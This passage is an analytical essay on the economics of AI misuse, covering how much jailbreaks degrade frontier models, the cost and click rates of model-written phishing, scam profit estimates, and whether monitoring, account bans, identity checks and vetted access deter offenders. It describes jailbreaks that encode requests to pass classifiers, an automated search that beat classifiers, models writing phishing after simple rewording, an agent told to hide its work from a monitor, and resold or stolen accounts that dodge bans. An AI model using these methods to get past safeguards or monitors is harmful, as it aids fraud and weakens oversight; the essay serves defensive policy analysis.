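A year later, Anthropic's researchers reached the opposite conclusion about their company's models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug-bounty participants and professional red-teamers attacking real defences, whereas Nikolić and colleagues had mainly used attacks from academic papers. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best result, as a determined attacker would. The table gives the percentage of questions that the weakest and strongest models answered correctly. The jailbroken figures are averages over all the jailbreaks.

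| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 65% | 39% | 92% | 87% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82% | 55% | 90% | 88% |
| Virology | 48% | 33% | 72% | 67% |
| Laboratory protocols | 54% | 38% | 67% | 67% |
| DNA cloning | 58% | 40% | 97% | 73% |
| Average tax | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

With its reasoning effort set to the maximum, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model, did without a jailbreak. An offender would therefore get better answers by jailbreaking the strongest model than by using a somewhat weaker one that needed no jailbreak.

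The older and newer findings are easier to reconcile given the attacks and models each tested. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguise the request in some kind of code. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the question and so never answered it, while the stronger models could decode it and still had enough capacity to reason. Nikolić and colleagues used few attacks of this kind. They also compared different sizes of a single 2024 model family, and even the largest was far less capable than Opus 4.6.

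DNA cloning questions account for nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% average loss, which would be about 3.5% without them. These questions require planning a long series of steps, which is closer to real laboratory work than recalling a fact. Losses were generally larger on questions that needed more reasoning, but five sets of questions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

An average over 28 jailbreaks may also be the wrong figure for an attacker, because most of the 28 can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The researchers tested this with 25 harmful biology requests on three models. Some elaborate codes got past the classifiers in 52% to 92% of cases, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The UK institute's automated attack got past them in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. So besides blocking some requests, the classifiers can force attackers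 to use jailbreaks that make the answers worse, but this mainly affects attackers who can't reproduce the institute's method.

A preliminary test suggested that jailbreaks reduce a model's performance more when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools. The researchers gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Its average score was 58.6% with no jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks reduced that by 40% on average. The reductions ranged from 1.7% for one simple code to 75.6% for the most damaging jailbreak. On most of the multiple-choice questions, the same model's score had fallen by only 8% to 15%.

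It isn't clear whether a real attacker would do better or worse than this. The agent was supposed to keep its work in code so that a monitor couldn't read it, but it wrote a quarter to nearly three-quarters of its steps in plain text, depending on the jailbreak, so a real monitor would probably have stopped it. However, a skilled attacker would adapt the jailbreak to the task, whereas the researchers mostly reused jailbreaks written for single questions. They advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

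### What multiple-choice scores leave out

Multiple-choice tests understate the damage to a model, because guessing among four options still scores 25%. If Haiku 4.5 guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, then its fall from 65% to 39% on the science questions means that the share it can answer without guessing fell from 53% to 19%. That is a loss of nearly two-thirds, compared with 40% in the raw scores. The adjustment makes much less difference for Opus 4.6, which rarely needs to guess.

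An offender also has no list of options to choose from. To grow a pathogen or make a chemical reaction work, they need instructions that get every important step right. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will get ten independent steps right 35% of the time. At 88% per step, that falls to 28%. So a jailbreak that lowers accuracy by about 2% per question reduces the chance of a complete plan by a fifth, but the plan would probably have failed even without that loss. Even a perfect plan doesn't provide materials, equipment or practical skill.

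Both studies used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, so their results may not apply to harmful requests. Some models respond to a harmful request with only the safe part of an answer, such as the names of licensed explosives specialists. A jailbreak might produce a long, fluent reply that leaves out the crucial details, and a test on ordinary biology wouldn't detect this.

A wrong answer matters less if the offender can spot it. A hacker can run code to see whether it works. If a jailbreak lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%, the hacker needs 2.5 attempts on average instead of 2, so the fees rise by only 25%. Someone trying to make a weapon may not discover a mistake for weeks, if ever. A scam email has no correct answer. Its quality depends on how many people fall for it, which neither study measured.

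A better test would give people a realistic harmful task and compare how they do with the jailbroken model, with the best free alternative and with no model. Companies have begun moving towards rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for a scale much like the one Anthropic began drafting after the Fable 5 suspension. Added capability is the hardest part for outsiders to grade, because they need a version of the model without safeguards. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to such versions.

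## What each harmful message costs and what it can earn

In 2023, Kang and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably produce malicious content economically, based on a comparison between the fee for generating a scam email with a model and what a person would be paid to write one. The fee can now be far lower. But a scammer also has to reach people, talk to them and get their money, and a cheaper email does little to reduce those costs.

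### The 2023 estimate

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the two best models tested, cost $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. The average personalised scam email in the experiments cost $0.0064 at that price, so it must have been about 320 tokens long.

OpenAI had not yet set an API price for ChatGPT, so Kang and colleagues used a public estimate of $0.0003 per token and calculated a cost of $0.016 per email. That looks like a mistake, because 320 tokens at $0.0003 each cost $0.096, which is almost the same as their lowest estimate of the cost of a human writer.

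For that estimate, Kang and colleagues took the lowest hourly wage of a call-centre worker in 2007, $1.24, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.80. At that wage, a call of median length, 3 minutes and 20 seconds, costs 10 cents, which they used as the price of a human-written email. If the worker needs 5 to 15 minutes instead, the price is 15 to 45 cents. They also reached the 15-to-45-cent range from the pay of people who write short summaries, $4 per summary, but only by assuming that scammers hire much cheaper labour and that emails are quicker to write, so this isn't much of an independent check.

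OpenAI soon offered ChatGPT through its API at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price, which cut the cost of generating the same email to $0.00064 and made the doubtful upper figure irrelevant.

In 2023, Kang and colleagues claimed only that the cost was "likely lower" than that of human effort. Their 2024 version claims that a model is 125 to 500 times cheaper. At the reduced fee of $0.00064, those multiples imply a human labour cost of 8 to 32 cents, which is close to the earlier range. At the original fee of $0.0064, the same wages would make the model only 12.5 to 50 times cheaper. The bigger claim therefore seems to come from OpenAI's price cut, with no new evidence about what scammers pay their workers.

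### What the comparison leaves out

The estimate is cautious on wages because it assumes $1.80 an hour, a very low rate that makes human-written emails look cheap. At $15 an hour, a five-minute email would cost $1.25.

The other omissions make the model look cheaper. Kang and colleagues left out the costs of jailbreaks and lost accounts, and assumed that nobody reads the emails before they go out. If the worker paid $1.80 an hour spends one minute checking each email, that adds 3 cents per email, nearly five times the original fee and 47 times the reduced one.

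A bigger problem with comparing the two prices is that a scammer who pays someone 45 cents for one good email can send it to a million people, which makes the labour cost per message practically zero. A model saves a lot of labour only if each message has to be different, for example because it mentions the recipient's job or answers something the victim wrote.

### How good the emails were

Kang and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could write that kind of message. They picked five common scams, including fake concert tickets and lottery winnings, and had each of five models write ten emails per scam. The researchers wrote a sceptical reply from the victim, and the model answered it. Three people rated each email from 1 to 5. In a second experiment, the models wrote investment scams for people in particular kinds of trouble, such as medical debt or a death in the family.

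| Average rating out of 5 | Convincing: first email | Convincing: answer to a sceptic | Personalised (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.26 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.31 | 4.09 | 3.83 |
| text-ada-001 (small) | 2.26 | 1.97 | 2.40 |
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 1.66 | 1.78 | 2.04 |
| GPT2-XL (2019) | 1.94 | 1.64 | 2.19 |

The gap between the top two models and the rest is far too big to be due to chance. But the raters had nothing to lose, and they saw no emails written by human scammers, so the scores can't show that ChatGPT was as good as the worker it would replace.

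*Context-Aware Spear Phishing (2026)* compared real phishing samples with emails a model wrote using people's public social media posts. Participants found the model's emails more realistic (an average of 4.17 against 3.77) and were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal. These are still survey opinions, and people read emails in a survey more carefully than those in their own inbox.

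### The same email at 2026 prices

OpenAI lists its cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50 per million output tokens. The two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, cost $40 per million in November 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | One 320-token email | 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, early 2023 | $20 | $0.0064 | $64 |
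| ChatGPT, after the 2023 price cut | $2 | $0.00064 | $6.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | $0.50 | $0.00016 | $1.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 2026 | $10 | $0.0032 | $32 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | $40 | $0.0128 | $128 |

This email now costs twice as much to generate with the best models as it did with text-davinci-003, but only a fortieth as much with a cheap model. Luna almost certainly writes better than ChatGPT did in early 2023, so a scammer who was satisfied with ChatGPT then has no reason to pay for Astra.

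The table leaves out the cost of the prompt and of any reasoning the model does before it answers. A 300-token prompt adds about a quarter of a cent on Astra, but the reasoning can cost more than the answer. When Willison had Astra draw a pelican on a bicycle, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at a high effort setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum.

### Whether people click

Several groups of researchers have sent model-written phishing emails to real people and counted how many clicked the link. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing (2023)*, an early trial with 112 people, 30% to 44% clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 19% to 28% for ordinary phishing emails. Emails that skilled people wrote using a set of persuasion rules did clearly better, at 69% to 79%.

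A year later, automated emails seemed to have caught up with those written by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built to search the web for information about each target and then write a tailored email, a technique called spear phishing. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The click rate was 12% for a reworded spam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for the automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct. The models refused requests that mentioned phishing, but most complied after simple rewording.

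Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The researchers also had two advantages that a real scammer lacks, because the participants had told them where they studied or worked and were expecting "targeted marketing emails".

The comparison with experts is also unreliable. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering a place on a research project, while the tool wrote one for each person. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 copies of the expert email, and 72% of those got a click, which implies that only about 5 of the other 13 did.

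*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the trial, includes figures for time and API fees. Researching a target and writing an email by hand took 34 minutes. With the tool and a human editor, it took under three minutes, and editors spent about a minute even on emails that needed no changes. A fully automated email cost about 4 cents in API fees, presumably mostly for the research, since the text alone would have cost a fraction of that.

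Two of the same researchers tested phishing emails on older people, whom scammers often target. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 emails, with text from five companies' models, to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, so 4.5% of the emails got a click. There was no comparison group, so an ordinary scam email might have done just as well. Emails from Meta's model got 8 of the 12 clicks and those from GPT got none, but only 33 emails came from GPT. With a true click rate of 4.5%, a batch that small would get no clicks about one time in five.

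Heiding and Lermen also tested how often six models would write scams aimed at older people, which most jailbreak tests don't cover. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. For each of the other four, at least one simple kind of prompt worked 70% of the time or more.

The best evidence comes from a far larger trial in Germany. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of its security training. Of the 3,177 people who received an email personalised by a model, 330 (10.4%) clicked. (The paper reports 10.0% because it divides by emails sent rather than received.) About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. A phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got clicks from 24 of 99 people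 (24%).

Czybik and colleagues overstate the effect of personalisation by a model when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and those employees clicked less in general. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had public information online, which allows a fairer comparison.

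| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by a model | Generic, written by a model | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not tried | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 6%. Personalisation therefore nearly doubled the click rate, but hardly raised it for the people with the most information online. Czybik and colleagues found that when the model had a lot of material, it paraphrased more and kept less closely to the details that made an email feel personal.

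The employees had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, so an unwarned workforce would probably click more. But the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through.

The emails cost under 3 cents each, including web searches and the rental of a graphics chip. Czybik and colleagues profiled the recipients and wrote the personalised emails with open-weight models of at most 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. A commercial model wrote one of the two generic emails and the made-up examples they used to train one of the open-weight models. A scammer who copied this method would have little need for a commercial API or a jailbreak.

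### Costs beyond the text

A scammer needs working email addresses and, for spear phishing, some facts about the recipients. Czybik and colleagues found public information for only 52% of the university's staff, although universities publish more about their employees than most organisations do. About a tenth of the emails never arrived.

Then the email has to get past the spam filter. Filters block internet domains that send too much mail, so scammers have to keep buying new ones, which Heiding and colleagues estimate costs a cent per email. That is about 60 times the price of having Luna write the text. Models may help scammers get past filters, since filters often look for known scam wording and a model can word every email differently. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one.

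But email providers can also use models to detect phishing. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, caught 97% of 363 phishing emails. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so few in the test, the true false-alarm rate could still be over 10%. Screening cost between $3 and $9 per 1,000 emails, and it should be much cheaper with today's small models.

A click doesn't always earn the scammer money. The victim may close the page, or enter a password that is useless without a second code. Banks also stop some payments. One volunteer who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently avoided losing money in a real scam because his bank declined the transaction. Scammers who do get paid usually need other people's bank accounts or a cryptocurrency service to move the money out of reach, and whoever provides these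 takes a share. A 2016 simulation by Konradt and others, which Heiding and colleagues cite, suggested that phishing paid so badly that only people with a strong taste for risk would do it.

### Why scammers write implausible emails

A scammer needs more than better text. Scammers could write plausible emails long before language models arrived, yet they kept sending the famous ones from Nigerian princes. The researcher Cormac Herley explained why in 2012. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, summarise his argument that most of the effort in such a scam goes into the long exchange in which the scammer persuades the victim to pay. A plausible email attracts many people who will realise halfway through that it is a scam, after using up hours of the scammer's time. An absurd email puts those people off at the start, so nearly everyone who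 replies is worth talking to.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an absurd email gets 20 replies per 10,000 messages and five of those people pay $100. A plausible one gets 200 replies, and ten people pay.

| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 20 | 200 |
| Money taken | $500 | $1,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $10 | $300 | A loss of $1,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $1 | $480 | $800 |

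When conversations are expensive, the scammer loses money with the better email instead of making a profit, even though it finds twice as many victims. A model that writes perfect first emails for free would therefore not help this scammer.

Schneier and Raghavan reply that models can also hold the conversation. One scammer with a laptop could then run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, in any language, and would no longer need to turn away people who are hard to fool. In the table, this corresponds to the drop in cost from $10 to $1 per conversation, which makes the plausible email the better choice.

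A dollar is a reasonable guess for the fee. Suppose the model writes 40 replies of 100 tokens each and, for each reply, processes the conversation so far, which averages 3,000 tokens. That makes 120,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, which cost about $1.12 on GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.4 cents on GPT-6 Luna, before any discount for repeated input.

It is harder to say whether a model can persuade people as well as an experienced scammer. Schneier and Raghavan were making a prediction in April 2023. The phishing trials ended when someone clicked, and Kang and colleagues tested only one reply to one sceptical email. A model that convinces half as many people as a human would may still be more profitable, because it costs so much less. But a scam that depends on phone calls, or on weeks of building trust, gives the model many more chances to make a mistake that the victim notices.

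### Profit from 10,000 messages

Heiding and colleagues estimate the revenue from one phishing email as

m × p × q

where m is the money a successful scam brings in, p the chance that the recipient clicks, and q the chance that a click leads to a payment. They set m at $136, an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q in phishing, so they borrowed one from legitimate online marketing, where the median conversion rate is 2.35%, with 0.6% in the worst industry and 7.9% in the best.

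With a click rate of 54%, an automated email earns $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 = $1.72. It costs 5 cents and takes a minute of the scammer's time, so the scammer earns $98 an hour above the global average wage, which Heiding and colleagues put at $2.25 an hour. An expert who writes emails by hand earns only $1.20 an hour above that wage. But the $98 depends heavily on a click rate measured on 26 volunteers, and it falls to about $15 with the 10.4% rate from the German trial. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, and they accept that this probably makes their profit estimates too high.

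The example below uses the German click rates and adds the missing costs. It compares three ways of writing to 10,000 people: one template for everybody, emails personalised by a model, and emails personalised by hand. It assumes that

- 9,000 of the emails arrive;
- 6% of recipients click on the template, 10% on the model's emails and 24.2% on the handwritten ones;
- 2.35% of those who click pay, and they pay $136 each;
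- the template costs nothing to write, a model's email costs 3 cents, and a handwritten one takes seven minutes at $2.25 an hour;
- each address costs a cent, and sending each email costs another cent;
- a fifth of those who click need an hour of conversation, also at $2.25;
- the people who move the money keep 40% of it.

The price of addresses, the amount of conversation and the 40% share are guesses.

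| | Template | Personalised by a model | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who click | 540 | 900 | 2,178 |
| People who pay | 12.7 | 21.2 | 51.2 |
| Money taken | $1,726 | $2,876 | $6,961 |
| Moving the money | $690 | $1,151 | $2,784 |
| Conversation | $243 | $405 | $980 |
| Addresses and sending | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Research and writing | $0 | $300 | $2,625 |
| **Profit** | **$593** | **$820** | **$372** |

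The model does best, but by less than its lower cost suggests. Its emails cost about a ninth as much as handwritten ones, but bring in less than half as much money. The handwritten emails also take 1,167 hours to write, and few people who write that well will work for $2.25 an hour.

The result depends far more on the conversion rate than on the price of text. The model's campaign loses $464 if 0.6% of those who click pay, and makes about $4,900 if 7.9% do. The example also assumes that people who click on a more convincing email are as likely to pay as the others, which Herley's argument gives us reason to doubt. If 2% of the people who clicked on the personalised email paid, instead of 2.35%, personalisation would earn the scammer nothing extra.

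Someone also has to build the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, which costs $16,120. A scammer earning $820 per 10,000 emails would have to send nearly 200,000 emails to recover that cost. Today's coding agents could probably build the tool for much less.

A scammer can send the template without using a model. The model's emails earn $227 more than the template per 10,000 emails, or about 2.3 cents per message. For a guarded API to be worth using, jailbreaks and lost accounts would have to cost the scammer less than that per message.

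## Whether monitoring, bans and identity checks make misuse uneconomic

To make its API uneconomic for scammers, a provider has to close their accounts often enough, and make new ones expensive enough, to add a few cents to the cost of each message. It can do this without catching every scammer. There is little public evidence on how long an offender's account lasts, so much of the argument relies on cost models.

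### A cost model for propaganda

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared three ways for a propagandist to produce n usable social media posts. Staff can write them by hand, review the output of a monitored API, or review the output of a model that the propagandist runs. The three costs are

By hand: n × w/L

Monitored API: (n/p₁) × (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)

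Own model: (n/p₂) × (w/(αL) + IC) + FC

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person reviews a post than writes one | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of having the model generate one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p₁, p₂ | Share of posts that are usable, from the API and from the propagandist's own model | Varies |
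| λ | Chance that the provider detects the misuse, per post generated | Varies |
| P | Cost to the propagandist of each detection | Half an hour to two hours' wages |
| FC | Fixed cost of getting a private model working | Varies |

Each post the API generates costs the propagandist the API fee, a reviewer's time and the expected loss from detection. If p₁ is the probability that a post is usable, each usable post takes 1/p₁ attempts on average, and the provider can detect the misuse from the rejected posts too.

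The wages and workloads come from press reports about Russian propaganda companies, and α from studies of programmers who use AI to complete their code. Musser ran the cost model with 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. On average, the language model became cheaper than human writing once 25% of its posts were usable, and 95% of the results fell between 12% and 51%. The threshold is low because someone who reviews posts six times as fast as they write them can discard five out of six and take no longer than if they had written the usable ones themselves. With 75% of posts usable and no monitoring, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million.

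Monitoring can cancel that saving, but the amount needed depends on the alternative to the API. The table below uses the middle of each range, assumes that 75% of the API's posts and 70% of an open-weight model's posts are usable, and leaves out fixed costs.

| Chance of detection per post generated | Monitored API, per usable post | Own model | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 cents | 10.1 cents | 36.5 cents |
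| 0.1% | 10.3 cents | 10.1 cents | 36.5 cents |
| 1% | 18.6 cents | 10.1 cents | 36.5 cents |
| 3% | 36.8 cents | 10.1 cents | 36.5 cents |

If the only alternative is writing posts by hand, the provider has to detect about one post in 34 before the propagandist gives up on the API. If the open-weight model is available, detecting one in 1,350 is enough. But switching to that model costs the propagandist only 0.7 cents more per post than an unmonitored API would have, or about $67,000 for ten million posts. Open-weight models therefore make it much easier for a provider to drive propagandists off its own service, but monitoring then does little to make propaganda more expensive.

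Musser reaches the same conclusion but gives a much higher figure for this case, $740,000, with a 95% range that extends to $3 million. That looks like a mistake, because the formula gives only about $930,000 even when every value is set to make the cost as high as possible. Musser also estimates that monitoring costs the propagandist less than $250,000 when the open-weight model is 90% as reliable as the API, and this figure fits the formula better.

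The fixed cost of preparing an open-weight model keeps small campaigns on the API. Musser estimates that if a propagandist could make an open-weight model as reliable as the API for $600, doing so would pay off after about 130,000 posts, assuming the API provider detects 0.1% of posts. In a companion article for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he worked, Musser suggests that a detection rate of roughly 1% may be enough to make propagandists switch to open-weight models.

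The model covers only the cost of producing text, and Musser acknowledges that maintaining a network of fake accounts may cost more. It also treats each ban as independent of earlier ones, but a provider might recognise a returning customer, or the customer might learn what triggers a ban. Propagandists also may not choose the cheapest method. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently by accident, which suggests that their operators were using a monitored service for convenience.

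### How long an account has to last

Musser assumes that a person reviews every post. If the offender skips that review, bans can make up nearly all the cost, because the API fee is tiny. Suppose each detection costs the offender $20, including a new account and lost time, and happens once per 1,000 outputs. That adds 2 cents to each output, about 31 times the $0.00064 fee for Kang and colleagues' scam email after OpenAI's 2023 price cut. But the total is still well below 10 cents, their lowest estimate for a human writer. The provider would have to catch the offender about once every 200 outputs to make a human writer cheaper.

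But human labour is no longer the cheapest alternative. The next table keeps the $20 penalty and uses the earlier estimates for a rented server running an open-weight model.

| Alternative to the API | Cost per email | Emails an API account must yield to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Human writer, lowest estimate | 10 cents | About 200 |
| Private server, 1,000 emails an hour | 2 cents | About 1,000 |
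| Private server, 12,000 emails an hour | 0.17 cents | About 19,000 |

A busy scam operation with its own server would therefore have little use for an API account that lasts for only 5,000 emails. The thresholds are proportional to the assumed $20 cost of replacing an account, so if that cost is $5, an account has to last only a quarter as long.

### Searching for a jailbreak on ordinary accounts

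Bans can add far more to the cost of finding a jailbreak than to the cost of using one, because a search involves so many failed attempts. The automated search that beat Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries and $330 in fees, on accounts exempt from bans. It generates a great many flags because it looks for prompts that the classifier only just blocks or only just allows, which reveal whether a small change has helped.

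If the classifier flags half the queries, the provider bans an account after 50 flags, and a new account costs $5, the search produces 330,000 flags and uses up 6,600 accounts. Those accounts cost $33,000, or 100 times the fees. All three numbers are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. For example, the accounts would cost $3,300 if the provider banned each one after 500 flags, and $165,000 if it did so after ten.

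A criminal group could afford $33,000 for a method it expected to use a million times, since that is 3.3 cents per use. But each account would last only 100 queries, and the provider would receive nearly identical text from thousands of new customers. A provider that noticed the pattern could close many of the accounts at once. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving the classifier alone may not stop the attack.

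### From flags to bans

Reviewing many messages together also helps a provider avoid banning innocent people. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of an honest customer's requests, at random, a customer who sends 1,000 requests will get half a flag on average, and only about 170 such customers in a million will get five or more. An offender with half their requests flagged will reach five after about ten requests. Banning customers after five flags therefore separates the two groups far better than banning them after one.

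The calculation does not hold for people whose work resembles misuse. If the filter flags 5% of a virologist's requests, 1,000 requests will produce 50 flags. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason. When an account crosses a risk threshold, the company may stop short of a ban and instead monitor the account more closely, block a wider range of answers, remove access to advanced biology or hacking help, or invite the customer to apply for vetted access. Automated systems carry out the deeper reviews, with people involved in some cases.

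Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Its figure for the second half was 1.45 million, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to No AI Lockout, a campaign on behalf of people who have lost access to AI services. However, Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or living in an unsupported country, so these totals include many people who never tried to produce anything harmful. The totals also don't show how much each account produced before it was closed, which is a required input for the cost models.

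Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some customers to prove their identity by photographing a physical government ID, and they may have to take a live selfie too. Anthropic says this typically takes under five minutes, so it is a small burden for most honest users, though it could be a large one for somebody who needs 6,600 accounts. However, the company checks only selected customers, for example when an account looks suspicious or when a customer wants certain capabilities.

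### Vetted access for sensitive work

OpenAI has gone further in cybersecurity by giving vetted defenders more help than other customers. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of this approach in February. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the programme's expansion in April as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

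OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary customers got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders could get the model to analyse malware or reproduce a published flaw on their own systems, but OpenAI still blocked their requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A smaller group got a more permissive model for work such as authorised break-in tests.

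The August version has two tiers for vetted customers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often a set of advanced hacking requests got an answer under each kind of access.

| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customer | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

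Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests. To get those requests answered, an offender would have to join Red or take over a member's account. Applicants go through identity checks and sign legal declarations about how they will use the model. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

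In Musser's terms, vetting increases P, the cost of detection. A banned user can replace an ordinary account for a few dollars, but may have no way to regain access to Red. OpenAI uses a similar approach for biology, where it vets whole organisations and reviews their intended uses. Such vetting is probably the strongest form of account enforcement, but it works only for subjects that most customers can do without, because OpenAI couldn't reasonably demand a security key and a legal declaration from everyone who wants help writing a routine email.

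### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

An offender can also avoid bans by renting access through somebody else's accounts. In China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services, a large market has grown up around "transfer stations", resellers that pass customers' requests to the official API and return the answers. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) found that these resellers usually charged 70% to 90% less than Anthropic.

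Resellers can charge so little partly because other people bear the costs. Suppliers create accounts in bulk to collect free credit, split one subscription among many users, or pay with stolen cards. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some resellers route requests through companies' unprotected customer-support bots. Qian also reports claims by Chinese developers that resellers make their real profit by selling customers' prompts and answers as training data, but could not verify how common this is.

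Some of the access is stolen. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a customer's account, and anyone who copies it can run up charges. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated cases in which a reseller began using an exposed key within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped it. A reseller can send tens of millions of requests a day. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who openly advertise stolen logins, along with software to check that they still work. A separate Okta article lists losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000 in three recent cases. The first may be the case Unit 42 describes. Both companies sell products to prevent such thefts.

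The trade extends beyond China. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a website that sold hijacked access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% off and accepted PayPal. Sysdig, another security company, considers this the first such operation with a clear marketplace behind it.

These prices count against the argument that bans make misuse uneconomic. If a reseller offered Claude Fable 5.2 at a tenth of the official price, a 320-token email would cost 0.13 cents instead of 1.28. The reseller would be covering the cost of lost accounts and still charging less than the provider.

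But most of the resellers' customers seem to be programmers and researchers, whose requests rarely trigger a misuse ban. A scammer or someone searching for a jailbreak would lose accounts much faster, giving the reseller good reason to charge more or refuse them. So the discount shows that accounts are cheap to replace under ordinary use, but not what access would cost someone whose requests keep getting flagged.

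People who buy access through resellers may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers and tested three of them closely. Of 24 models on sale, 11 failed a test that used questions designed to reveal a model's identity, and another three gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the versions sold by the three resellers scored about 37%.

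A scammer might not mind, since a weaker model can write a good enough email. Someone who needs the best model for hacking or biology would be wasting their money, and might not realise it. The resold models' safety behaviour was also erratic. Some gave less harmful answers than the official versions, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

Resale also makes bans less precise. The provider sees only the reseller's account and internet address, and the offender's requests are mixed with other customers'. Qian argues that this weakens even monitoring that looks for patterns across accounts, particularly if an offender spreads a project over several of them. When the provider closes an account, the account's suppliers can replace it within hours. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one such network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, three times as many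 as the hypothetical jailbreak search would need.

Identity checks should raise the price of an account, but they can be beaten too. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete them in person. The best available price for a black-market identity comes from Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes to prove that each user is a different person. Sellers offered verified scans for under $30. If a verified AI account also cost $30, the 6,600 accounts would cost $198,000 instead of $33,000. For scam emails, an account that lasted for 1,000 messages would add 3 cents to the cost of each, more than the 2.3 cents that personalisation earned. Checking every customer could therefore make a real difference to both kinds of misuse, even with a black market in identities.

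### What honest customers give up

Checking everyone would require millions of people to hand over a passport or driving licence to prevent misuse by a small minority. TechRadar reported that Anthropic's limited checks had already worried some users, who feared the company would keep their data or use it for other purposes. Anthropic says a contractor, Persona, holds the photographs, and that its contracts allow their use only for verification and fraud prevention. These promises wouldn't stop a thief from misusing stolen data. The checks also exclude people who have only a digital ID or a temporary paper one.

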